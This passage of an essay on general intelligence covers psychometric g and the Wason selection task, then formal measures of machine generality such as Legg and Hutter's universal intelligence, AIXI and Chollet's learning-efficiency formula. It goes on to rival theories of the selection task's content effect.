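| Mutualism | Separate processes help one another to develop | No |
| Process overlap | Many tests depend on the same few executive processes | No, but the executive processes are |

*Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, a published reply to Kovacs and Conway, suggests that g is probably a real psychological trait that tests reflect, even if at the biological level it is only a sum of many different things. The question is hard to settle with test scores because the rival models can predict the same correlations. The answer also makes little difference to the usefulness of IQ tests. Kovacs and Conway accept that an index can predict important life outcomes, and that sufficiently varied sets of tests all yield practically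 the same general factor.

It matters more for the dispute about specialised mechanisms. If process overlap theory is right, people have domain-general processes that they use on many kinds of problem, as critics of massive modularity maintain. If mutualism is right, every process could be specialised and the general factor would still appear. Harmful mutations that slightly damage many separate mechanisms could also produce a general factor. Cosmides and Tooby could therefore accept everything in Carroll's hierarchy and still think that the mind consists mostly of specialised programs. Evolutionary psychologists have said little about the subject. Scott Barry Kaufman recalls in Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* that when he asked Tooby what he made of general intelligence, Tooby answered, "To heck if I know!"

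### Whether g predicts success on the selection task

Most experiments on the selection task cannot show whether people who reason well about one kind of content also reason well about another, because they give each person only one or two problems, which is too few to measure anyone's ability accurately.

Kaufman and colleagues avoided this difficulty by collecting many answers from each person. Their 112 participants, aged 16 to 18, attended a selective college in Cambridge, England. Each participant read 14 short stories, each containing a rule, and judged five cards per story, making 70 decisions in total. They had 20 seconds to read each story and four seconds to decide whether each card, shown one at a time, needed turning over. Late answers counted as wrong. The fifth card repeated one of the four usual types so that nobody could work out the last answer by elimination.

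Five of the stories were about social exchange, with rules such as "If you borrow my motorcycle, then you have to wash it". Four were about precautions, such as wearing a wetsuit to surf in cold water. The other five had arbitrary rules, such as requiring diet soda to be in a purple container. Kaufman and colleagues calculated g from the participants' scores on separate tests of abstract, verbal and spatial reasoning, learning, working memory and speed.

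Participants showed the usual content effect. They judged over 85% of the cards correctly for social exchange and for precautions, and did significantly worse with arbitrary rules. But people who did well on one kind of rule also tended to do well on the others. Scores for arbitrary rules correlated at 0.28 with scores for precautions and at 0.42 with scores for social exchange, and those two correlated with each other at 0.63. All three also correlated with g.

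| Kind of rule | Reliability of the score | Correlation with g | Correlation with g, corrected for reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Precaution | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Social exchange | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

Reliability measures how consistent a test's items are with one another, with a maximum of 1. An unreliable score contains a lot of noise, which weakens its correlation with anything else. Kaufman and colleagues think this is the main reason g predicted arbitrary reasoning less well than social reasoning. The last column shows each correlation after the standard correction, which divides it by the square root of the reliability. The gap between arbitrary rules and social exchange narrows only from 0.19 to 0.15, so noise explains a small part of it.

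The result goes against a prediction by Kanazawa, who thinks general intelligence evolved to deal with novelty. If so, it should help people with arbitrary rules but not with cheating and danger, which our ancestors faced all the time. Kaufman and colleagues found that it helped with all three and, if anything, helped least with arbitrary rules. They suggest that familiar situations can also become too complicated for a specialised mechanism to handle alone.

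It is less of a problem for Cosmides and Tooby, whose theory is about what people have in common and does not predict who will do best. The high correlation between performance on precaution and social exchange problems is harder for them to explain, because they attribute the two to separate mechanisms. The correlation rises to 0.90 after correction for reliability, and an earlier study by Deidre Reis and colleagues, using a longer version of the same task, found a correlation of 0.87. One would expect correlations this high if people used the same ability for both. But Reis and colleagues also found some evidence of a difference. People with more emotional intelligence did better on social exchange, and people more inclined to avoid harm did better on precautions, even after the researchers allowed for performance on the other kind of problem.

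Earlier studies of g and the selection task disagreed, according to Kaufman and colleagues. Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported in 1998 that intelligence was more strongly related to success with arbitrary rules than with realistic ones. Paul Klaczynski found the opposite in 2001. Roger Dominowski and Pamela Dallob found in 1995 that intelligence was related about equally to both. These studies used few problems, so chance could account for some of the disagreement. Van Lier and colleagues found that a test of resisting tempting answers predicted success only on the descriptive rule. This is similar to Stanovich and West's result, but it too relied on few problems, with only one per person.

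The new study cannot settle the disagreement because it had no purely abstract items, and even the rule about purple containers came with a story. It therefore did not test Stanovich and West's idea that intelligence matters most when a problem has no realistic setting. The participants were also brighter than average, which tends to weaken correlations with g, and the four-second limit may have changed how they reasoned.

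In 2008, Vittorio Girotto and Katya Tentori compared the abstract puzzle with a social contract version in the same people. Everyone who solved the abstract version also solved the social one, but only 28% of those who failed the abstract version did. This is direct evidence that some people solve one version and fail the other. One would also expect this result if people differed in a common ability and the abstract version required more of it.

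### A content effect and a general factor in the same scores

The table shows a large content effect and a strong general factor in the same data. It gives invented scores for four people who each answered 20 selection tasks about letters and numbers, 20 selection tasks about social contracts, and 20 vocabulary questions.

| | Letters and numbers | Social contracts | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
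| Ada | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Ben | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| Cleo | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Dan | 8 | 19 | 14 |
| Average | 4 (20%) | 15 (75%) | 12 (60%) |

All four people do much better on selection tasks about social contracts than on the other kind, by an average of 55 percentage points. Yet scores on the two kinds correlate at 0.96, and each correlates with vocabulary at 0.79. The method used on Spearman's table gives loadings of 0.98 for each kind of task and 0.81 for vocabulary, so a general factor accounts for 86% of the variation. Four people would be far too few for a real study, but the same correlations in a larger sample would give the same result.

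A content effect and a general factor can also both be absent. Suppose four people score 3, 3, 5 and 5 on one kind of problem and 3, 5, 3 and 5 on the other. The averages are equal, so there is no content effect for the group, and the correlation is zero, so there is no general factor either. Two of the four people still do better on one kind of problem than on the other.

If general intelligence means g, the first premise of the argument from the selection task is false, because a population can have a strong general factor even if all its members treat isomorphic problems differently. Kaufman and colleagues' results suggest that this is roughly true of real people, although g predicts their scores much less well than it predicts the invented ones. Its correlation with reasoning about social exchange is 0.44, which accounts for only 19% of the variation, and its correlation with reasoning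 about arbitrary rules is 0.25, which accounts for 6%.

### What differences between people leave out

If general intelligence is defined as g, failures on the selection task don't count against it, but the definition no longer describes how general the human mind is. Kovacs and Conway give the example of the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still think but would have no g, because there would be nobody left to differ from. A population of identical people would also have no g, however brilliant or limited they were.

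Factor analysis cannot detect anything that people share equally. If everyone passes a test, the scores do not vary, so they cannot correlate with anything. Learning to speak is remarkable compared with what other animals can learn, but nearly all children do it, so a test of whether adults can speak would contribute almost nothing to g. A puzzle that everyone failed would also contribute nothing. Intelligence tests could therefore produce exactly the general factor they produce now even if the human mind had no way of recognising that two problems have the same form.

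This is an old division in psychology. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, trace it to a 1957 paper by Lee Cronbach, who described one discipline that studies general mechanisms and another that studies how individuals differ. They want to join the two with models that derive the differences from the mechanisms, as mutualism tries to do. Until such a model is accepted, a high loading on g is evidence that a test separates people in the same way as other tests, but not that people solve the tests by the same means or that the tests cover most of what a mind could learn.

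## The view that generality is a quantity relative to a range of tasks

The general factor describes how people differ, so nobody can use it to score a single mind. Computer scientists need such a score because the machines they want to compare may have little in common with people or with each other. Several of them treat generality as a matter of degree, so that one system can be more general than another over a stated range of tasks, but none is general outright. Their proposals differ in which tasks they include, how they weight them, and whether they score what a system can do or how efficiently it learns.

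### A score over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, chose the widest range they considered reasonable. They imagine an agent that acts and an environment that answers each action with an observation and a reward. The environment could be a game of chess, or a playground slide where the agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom and a larger one for climbing up and sliding down. The agent's universal intelligence is

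*Υ = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V*

- The environments are all those that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in an environment.
- K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of program halves the weight.

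There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An intelligent person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. With these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

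Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, gets a very low score. It earns a high reward in one complex environment, which has a small weight, and almost none elsewhere. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it earns a little reward in a great many environments. Legg and Hutter do not know what a human would score. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but they describe much of the brain as "quite specialised" for the human senses and wonder whether some learning algorithms might compare well with it.

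### The agent with the highest score

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, reaches the maximum. At every step, AIXI considers all the computable environments that fit its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and works out what would follow from each possible action. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. Even if one could, calculating all possible futures would take far too long. So if "fully general" means having the highest universal intelligence, only a hypothetical system qualifies, as the last step of the argument from the selection task suggests. The measure can still rank real agents, but their scores are uncomputable too, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to find a practical substitute.

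Even AIXI would not do equally well on all isomorphic problems. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of 1,000 digits one at a time, and every digit is 0. In a second version, someone tosses a coin for each digit and changes the 0 to a 1 if it lands heads. Anyone who knows the tosses can turn a solution of one version into a solution of the other. AIXI would normally soon learn to predict the zeros in the first version, because a very short program prints them. In the second version, no predictor, including AIXI, would average more than 500 correct answers, since each digit is as likely to be 1 as 0.

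The original argument's first premise, that a general intelligence would treat isomorphic problems alike, is therefore too strong for a learner that has to discover the translation from experience. This doesn't excuse failure on the card puzzle, because the experimenter states the rule about D and 3 in full and the participant has no hidden code to discover.

### How the choice of programming language changes the ranking

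A pattern that takes one instruction to describe in one programming language may take many in another, so K depends on the language, or formally on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. This can matter a lot. In an invented case with only three environments, the environments that need long programs in the first language have short ones in the second.

| Environment | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | K and weight in the first language | K and weight in the second language |
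|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 bit, 0.5 | 3 bits, 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 2 bits, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 1 bit, 0.5 |

In the first language, agent A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525, and agent B scores 0.500. In the second, B leads by 0.650 to 0.2625, although both agents behave exactly as before.

Legg and Hutter knew of the problem and offered the partial defence that a change of language can lengthen the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a very long file. But K is an exponent here, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. In the invented case, a two-bit change in two of the environments was enough to reverse the ranking.

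*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how extreme the effect can be. It describes an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it gets the maximum reward or no reward from then on. One can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent that makes the right first move then scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001. If AIXI, designed for a different machine, would make the wrong move, it scores near the bottom. A similar construction can bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score. Hutter co-invented the measure, and he and Leike conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

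The obvious reply is that such machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter expect switching between simple machines to have little effect on the ranking of highly intelligent agents, and they report that natural choices of machine did not much change the order of the simple agents they examined. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive one from the length of the program each machine needs to imitate the others, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another option is to require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but the standard machine must still be chosen.

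Another remedy is to narrow the range, as the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo did in the C-test, which consists of puzzles such as continuing the series a, d, g, j. He included only puzzles whose simplest answer (here m) is much simpler than any alternative, so a modest change of language is less likely to affect which answer counts as correct.

Ranking agents by generality without weighting tasks is possible only over a range narrower than all computable environments. Without weights, one agent counts as more general than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent meets this condition over all computable environments. Wherever two agents first act differently, there is an environment that gives full reward for one action and nothing for the other, and a second environment that does the reverse.

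### Scoring how efficiently a system learns

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its results. They accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it worked in enough environments. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that this leaves out what matters, because developers can raise a system's skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. For example, OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

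Chollet's own formula therefore scores the efficiency of learning. In outline, each task in a stated scope contributes

*value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)*

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. The other terms compare what the system has with the shortest program that would perform the task well enough.

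- Priors are the share of the information in that program that the system contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, as a proportion of the same program's length. A slow learner, which needs to meet the same information repeatedly, accumulates more of it.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing if one had both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

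Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. The shortest rule that fits the training examples may therefore leave out information that a learner needs later.

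Suppose two learners master a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If value and skill are each 1, a learner that needs 0.3 of experience scores 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and one that needs 0.9 scores 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. A program that contains the whole solution from the start scores 0, because it has nothing to generalise. Deep Blue therefore gets little credit here too, but this time because its designers supplied the skill.

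Chollet describes general intelligence as a spectrum, "not a binary property", and a system's place on it depends on the scope of tasks considered. Human bodies evolved for life on the African savannah but can swim across lakes and play basketball. They would not survive in most of the universe, so he calls their abilities general "but only in a limited sense". He argues that human cognition follows the same pattern. People can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when the goal is the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule based on going to the farthest point. They are excellent at fitting flat shapes together, much worse in three dimensions and effectively helpless in four.

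Goldfeder and colleagues call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms. The phrase would be contradictory if generality were all or nothing, but Chollet denies that it is. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a different doubt. It accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but not that the broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning.

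### Evenness across problems of equal difficulty

An agent can score well on either formula by being very good at a few tasks that carry most of the weight. Agent A beat agent B this way in the first language. Hernández-Orallo and others have tried to measure evenness separately.

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) groups problems by difficulty and calculates how much an agent's results vary within each group. An agent is more general if its results vary less. One that solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it has no variation within any group, so its generality is infinite. This is true even if the level is low, so an agent whose limit is difficulty 2 is as general as one whose limit is difficulty 5. Generality is therefore separate from ability, which fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that a mind could be broad without being especially good at anything.

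Sorting problems by difficulty also reveals differences that an average can hide. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) describes two agents, one of which does better on problems of difficulty 3 and the other on problems of difficulty 7. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that once researchers have plotted success against difficulty, a hidden quantity called "intelligence" adds nothing to what the curve shows.

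### What failing the card puzzle costs

On Legg and Hutter's measure, failing the card puzzle barely lowers a score. If the shortest program that presents the puzzle has 100 bits, its weight is less than one part in 10^30. Solving the bar puzzle would normally add even less, because a program that describes a bouncer, drinks and ages needs more information than one that describes letters and numbers. If that program is 20 bits longer, the bar puzzle has about a millionth of the card puzzle's weight. The measure therefore tends to give more weight to bare, abstract problems of the kind people find hard. It also counts reward over the whole interaction, so people who start badly and improve with feedback can still earn much of the total.

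Chollet's formula can give almost no weight to failure on a problem isomorphic to one the learner already solves, although failing such an easy step looks like a serious weakness. The formula multiplies each task's contribution by its generalisation difficulty, which Chollet defines, from one task to another, as the share of the second solution that is missing once one has the first. For isomorphic problems this share is close to zero, provided that the translation is short compared with the solution. The second task then contributes almost nothing, whether or not the learner solves it.

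If bar puzzles and card puzzles form a single task, with bar puzzles for training and card puzzles for the final test, a learner that masters only the bar puzzles fails the task and gets no credit for its training. Its score therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts the two versions as one task or two.

The failure can lower a person's generality score most when the score measures evenness. Take someone who always solves the bar version and never the card version. *On the Measure of a Model* relates difficulty to the resources that a task requires, and the same four-card check solves both versions, so one could put them in the same group. Evenness then measures content-independence, and this person's scores of 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible. But if difficulty means the share of people who fail, the card version belongs in a harder group, which removes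 the content effect by definition. Neither group shows any variation, so the same person counts as perfectly general.

### Whether the range decides the answer

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence relative to a range of tasks. Anyone who claims that a system is an AGI must specify a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. Majumdar argues that without this specification, the claim is undefined rather than false. To qualify, the system must meet nine conditions, including success on most tasks, benefit from earlier tasks, and robustness to specified changes.

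The proof that the frequencies matter uses a system that does one task well and another badly. With suitable pass marks, the system can qualify if only the first task ever comes up, and it fails if only the second does. Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the frequencies can disqualify a system, but the theorem behind this claim requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. If a system is allowed to fail 5% of tasks, shifting 6% of the weight to a task it cannot do is always enough to disqualify it, but shifting 1% is enough only if the system was already near the limit. A system that could do every task in the set would meet the condition on breadth whatever the frequencies were.

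Humans have gaps, so whether they pass on breadth depends on how frequent different tasks are in the range. With the same 5% limit, people who failed every abstract selection task but nothing else would pass if such puzzles made up 1% of the range and fail if they made up 10%. The condition on robustness bears more directly on the content effect. Majumdar's examples of permitted changes include paraphrases. If replacing beer with D is also permitted, people who fail after too many replacements of this kind are not robust, but otherwise those failures don't count against their robustness.

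An evaluator's choice of range therefore largely determines how general humans appear. Chollet says that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". He recommends the human scope because it is the only one that researchers can meaningfully assess at present, and he notes that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can perform. Humans are bound to look fairly general over a range chosen this way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's five-level scale, on which a "fully general" system can do all human cognitive tasks. A cognitive ability that no human has would not raise a machine's rating on that scale.

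It is circular to use such a range to prove that humans are general, but not to compare how much of it chimpanzees or programs can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues also need a range, because they want AI researchers to aim for systems that can learn to outdo people at anything important, and someone has to decide what is important.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by fixing the range before they see the results and then checking how much the ranking depends on the weights. Agent A beats agent B only if environment 1 has more than about 55% of the total weight, so someone who thinks it deserves roughly a third can conclude that B is better without choosing an exact weight. The difference between what people and chimpanzees can learn would probably also remain under most reasonable weightings.

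Changing how the tasks are weighted cannot remove the gap between scores on the bar and card versions either, because the weights affect only the average. An evaluator can remove the gap only by leaving one version out or treating the two as different problems.

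## Whether the two versions of the selection task are the same problem

The argument against human generality depends on the card and bar versions being isomorphic. Psychologists often assume they are; Holyoak and Cheng (1995), for example, call problems about social regulations "isomorphs" of Wason's task. Matching D with beer and 7 with the 16-year-old shows that corresponding cards could reveal a violation. But the experimenter asks a different question about the cards in each version, and people may also hope to learn different things by turning a card, or notice different cards because of the wording. If such differences explain why people solve one version and fail the other, the pair is poor evidence about how they treat equivalent problems.

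### Testing a rule and enforcing one

Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that "if" works differently in the two versions. The law the bouncer enforces places a requirement on beer drinkers, so a subject can take the requirement for granted and look for people who don't meet it. The card rule about D and 3 requires nothing of anyone and may be false, so the subject has to judge the whole conditional. Ken Manktelow and David Over had already argued in 1991 that a theory of deontic reasoning must include the value people place on different outcomes.

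Stenning and van Lambalgen (2001), in *Semantics as a Foundation for Psychology*, argue that explanations of the task lack a good account of what its key expressions mean to the people taking it. They later questioned participants who were choosing their cards, and Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird describe the findings in a supplement to *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, the 2018 version of their meta-analysis. Some people may take the rule to allow exceptions, in which case it is hard to see how four cards could prove it false. People may also treat the cards as a sample from a larger pack, assume that an honest experimenter would not state a false rule, or realise that what they find on one card could make another irrelevant.

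These problems hardly arise in the bar version. Participants are not testing the law, so they don't have to decide whether an exception would refute it or whether the experimenter is honest. Each customer is also a separate case.

Genot (2012), in *Information Processing and Constraint Satisfaction in Wason's Selection Task*, explains how turning one card can make another irrelevant. The usual instructions tell people to choose only the cards they must turn. Suppose someone turns the D first. If there is a 5 on the back, the rule is false and the 7 no longer matters. If there is a 3, the 7 still needs turning. This plan always settles whether the rule is true, sometimes with one card, while the official answer always uses two. In the bar version, a bouncer who finds that the beer drinker is underage must still check the 16-year-old, because the bouncer wants to catch every offender.

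The two versions are therefore the same problem if the task is to list every card that could reveal a violation, but not if it is to find out whether a rule is true by turning over as few cards as possible. This difference could explain why many people choose the D alone, if they plan to turn over the 7 only when they have to. It does not explain why even more people choose the D and the 3, since the 3 can never reveal a violation.

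Researchers can test how much the question matters by keeping it the same across rules. The young children in Harris and Núñez's study always had to find the picture that broke a rule, yet they did much better with deontic rules than with descriptive ones. In the experiments by Cosmides and colleagues on permission rules, every subject looked for violations, but success still depended heavily on the story.

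In 2001, Vittorio Girotto and colleagues presented a rule as either a description or a regulation, and gave the same people more than one version. With either presentation, they could get people to choose P and Q more often, or P and not-Q more often. So although testing a rule and enforcing one are different tasks, the difference cannot account for the whole content effect.

### What each card can be expected to reveal

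Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, defend the people who turn the 3. They propose that people treat the card puzzle as a search for information, like a scientist choosing an experiment. Suppose someone wants to know whether eating tripe makes people sick. Asking tripe eaters how they feel is useful, and asking sick people whether they have eaten tripe may be too. Asking healthy people whether they have eaten it is less useful if tripe is an unusual food, because nearly all of them will say no whether or not it makes people sick.

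Their model compares two hypotheses. Under dependence, p always brings q. Under independence, p makes no difference to q. The best card is the one that should most reduce a person's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. If one of them has probability x, the uncertainty in bits is

*−x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)*

This is 1 when the odds are even and 0 when the person is certain.

In the original model, the share of q cards depends on which hypothesis is true, and turning the not-p card has a value of exactly zero. Oaksford and Chater's 2003 revision, *Optimal data selection*, keeps the shares of p and q the same under both hypotheses and lets the rule have exceptions. The example here follows the revision but allows no exceptions. Suppose that 10% of cards have p, 20% have q, and the two hypotheses are equally likely. The value of turning the p card is then as follows.

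1. Under dependence, the back is certain to show q. Under independence, the chance is 20%. The average is 60%.
2. If the back shows not-q, dependence is false and no uncertainty remains.
3. If it shows q, the odds move to 5 to 1 in favour of dependence, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty.
4. On average, 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits remain. The person started with 1 bit, so the expected gain is 0.61.

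Turning the q card is less informative. Half of q cards have a p on the back under dependence, compared with a tenth under independence. A p turns up 30% of the time on average and again leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise the odds are 9 to 5 against dependence, which leaves 0.94 bits. The expected gain is 1 − (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.94), or about 0.15 bits.

The table adds the other two cards and shows what happens if q is more common. Its last column gives the average choices in Oaksford and Chater's review of earlier experiments, as reported in *Bayesians Too Should Follow Wason* (Vindrola and Crupi, 2022).

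| Card | Expected gain in bits if 20% of cards have q | Expected gain in bits if 50% have q | People who choose the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.61 | 0.31 | 89% |
| q | 0.15 | 0.01 | 62% |
| not-q | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25% |
| not-p | 0.01 | 0.002 | 16% |

When q is fairly rare, ranking the cards by expected gain gives the same order as people's choices. When half the cards have q, the not-q card has a higher expected gain than the q card. The defence therefore depends on Oaksford and Chater's rarity assumption, that people treat both p and q as uncommon. They argue that this is a sensible default because the properties in everyday causal claims are usually uncommon.

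Vindrola and Crupi object that the assumption is unjustified in the puzzle about vowels and even numbers, because there is no reason to expect fewer even numbers than odd ones. They set the share of even numbers at one half and varied the share of vowels in steps of 0.01. In every case they tested, the odd-number card was more informative than the even-number card.

Their objection is weaker against the rule about D and 3. If every letter is equally likely, and so is every digit, one card in 26 has a D and one in ten has a 3, and by the same calculation the 3 is worth about seven times as much as the 7. But people also turned the even-number card in Wason's early experiments, where the most popular answer was P and Q. To explain that, Oaksford and Chater have to suppose that people apply an everyday habit to a puzzle it doesn't suit.

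A more basic difficulty is that the experimenter asks whether the rule holds for the four cards on the table. Turning the D and the 7 always answers that question, while the back of the 3 gives at most weak evidence about a larger pack. Even if Oaksford and Chater are right, people who turn the 3 are reasoning well about a different question.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to probabilities. Kirby found in 1994 that they chose the not-q card more often when p was more common. The model predicts this, since the expected gain from the not-q card rises from 0.05 to 0.31 bits when the share of p goes from 10% to 50%. But when Hattori tested a later version of the model in 2002, most of his participants were not sensitive to probabilities.

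According to Genot's summary, Oaksford and Chater think people have a different goal in the bar version, where they want to uphold a social rule and so look for every possible offender. A single habit of choosing useful cards could then produce both the usual answer to the card puzzle and the correct answer in the bar.

### Relevance and matching

Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that people choose their cards while understanding the rule, before they do any deliberate reasoning about it. Their explanation comes from relevance theory, an account of communication on which a statement is more relevant the more it changes what the hearer believes, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. A hearer can draw three inferences from "if D, then 3":

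- A card with a D has a 3. This makes the D seem relevant.
- There are cards with both a D and a 3. This makes the D and the 3 seem relevant.
- There is no card with a D and without a 3. This makes the D and the 7 seem relevant.

The last inference usually takes the most effort, so most people stop before they reach it. An experimenter can get more correct answers by using a story that makes a case of P without Q, such as an under-age drinker, important and easy to imagine. This theory predicts that a descriptive rule will be as easy as a deontic one if the story does this, and that a deontic rule will be hard if the story doesn't. Girotto and colleagues' 2001 experiment supports this prediction.

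If Sperber and his colleagues are right, the selection task is a poor way to study reasoning. Fiddick et al. (2000), who include Cosmides and Tooby, accept that content effects are evidence for specialised mechanisms only if no theory without such mechanisms explains them better. But they argue that a specialised mechanism for social exchange takes over before general comprehension has determined the answer. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task*, maintain instead that comprehension comes first. So the two sides disagree about whether a specialised process determines people's choices in the bar version, though neither thinks people use formal logic to choose.

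The psychologist Jonathan Evans suggested that people given the abstract puzzle simply pick the cards the rule mentions, which he called matching bias. With the rule "if D, then 3", someone who matches picks the same cards as someone trying to confirm the rule. With "if D, then not 3", someone who matches still picks D and 3, but someone trying to confirm the rule picks D and a number other than 3.

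| Strategy | "If D, then 3" | "If D, then not 3" |
|---|---|---|
| Look for violations | D and 7 | D and 3 |
| Look for cases that confirm the rule | D and 3 | D and 7 |
| Match the cards to the words | D and 3 | D and 3 |

When Evans tested rules with a negative second half in 1972, about 60% of people gave the correct answer, which in this example is D and 3. They could hardly have been trying to confirm the rule, or they would have chosen the 7. If they had understood how to look for violations, it would be strange for so few people to do it when the rule has no "not".

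But the other theories also predict this result, so it does not prove that people merely match. According to relevance theory, "if D, then not 3" directly denies that a D and a 3 occur together, so people can imagine the counterexample without effort. In Oaksford and Chater's model, most cards are "not 3", so turning one such as the 7 reveals very little. If 10% of cards have a D and 80% do not have a 3, the expected information from turning the 3 is 0.05 bits, compared with only about 0.001 for the 7.

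Putting "not" in the first half of the rule is a harder test for matching. With "if not D, then 3", people who match should still choose the D and the 3, although the correct cards are the F and the 7. Ragni and colleagues report that negatives in this position mainly make choices more varied, and ask why people should match the second half of a rule but not the first.

Changing the wording of the cards is another way to separate matching from reasoning. A card showing a 7 is only implicitly a case of "not 3". A card that reads "not 3" mentions the 3, so someone who picks cards by their words has no reason to pass over it. Earlier researchers had found that such explicit negations eliminated matching bias. *Matching bias in the selection task is not eliminated by explicit negations* (Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder, 2008) reports a strong bias with implicit negations and a weaker one with explicit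 negations, so the wording of the cards explains only part of the bias.

### An attempt to eliminate theories

By 2018 there were 16 theories of the selection task. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird tried to reduce the number by testing three predictions against their collection of 228 experiments:

1. Only four selections should occur more often than chance: P, P and Q, P with Q and not-Q, and P and not-Q.
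2. Whether people choose one card should depend on whether they choose another.
3. More people should choose P and not-Q when the experimenter makes counterexamples easier to notice.

To test the second prediction, they used 99 experiments that had recorded all 16 possible selections. For each experiment, they ran 10,000 simulations in which simulated people chose each card as often overall as the real participants had, but independently of the other cards. The real selections were usually less varied than the simulated ones, as expected if people choose cards in combination.

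Ragni and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported all three predictions and ruled out 14 of the 16 theories, including the cheater detector, permission schemas, relevance theory, optimal data selection, Evans's theories and Stenning and van Lambalgen's. One of the two remaining theories was their own, which developed from a 1970 proposal by Johnson-Laird and Wason. In this theory, intuition leads people to examples of a rule, and only some people go on to deliberate about counterexamples. The other was the inference-guessing model in Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder's *The Abstract Selection Task* (2007), in which people either infer which cards to turn or decide about each card separately, for instance by guessing. Ragni and colleagues preferred their own theory because it fitted the data about as well with fewer adjustable parameters.

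David Kellen and Karl Christoph Klauer, a co-author of the rival model, disputed the result. In their abstract, reproduced in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), they question whether some of the predictions can distinguish between theories. They also object that Ragni and colleagues' model often fails to account for the data and is non-identifiable, meaning that different parameter values fit the data equally well.

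Kellen and Klauer also warned against inferring from pooled data that individuals choose their cards in combination. Suppose half the participants are eager and choose the 3 and the 7 with a probability of 80% each, while the other half are cautious and choose each with a probability of 20%. Everyone decides about the two cards independently. Over the whole group, half choose the 3 and half choose the 7, so 25% would choose both if the choices were independent across the group. The actual figure is 34%, the average of 64% among the eager participants and 4% among the cautious ones.

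Ragni and Johnson-Laird replied that when they randomly split the data from one experiment into two groups 10,000 times, the signs of dependence never disappeared from both groups at once. But a random split leaves eager and cautious people in both groups, so it cannot rule out this explanation. They had a better argument against the inference-guessing model, which treats the choice of P, Q and not-Q together as a guess. In 1969 Wason had led people towards the solution, for example by getting them to imagine what was on the other side of a card. By the end, 53% chose those three cards and 31% chose the correct two, which is more agreement than independent guesses would produce.

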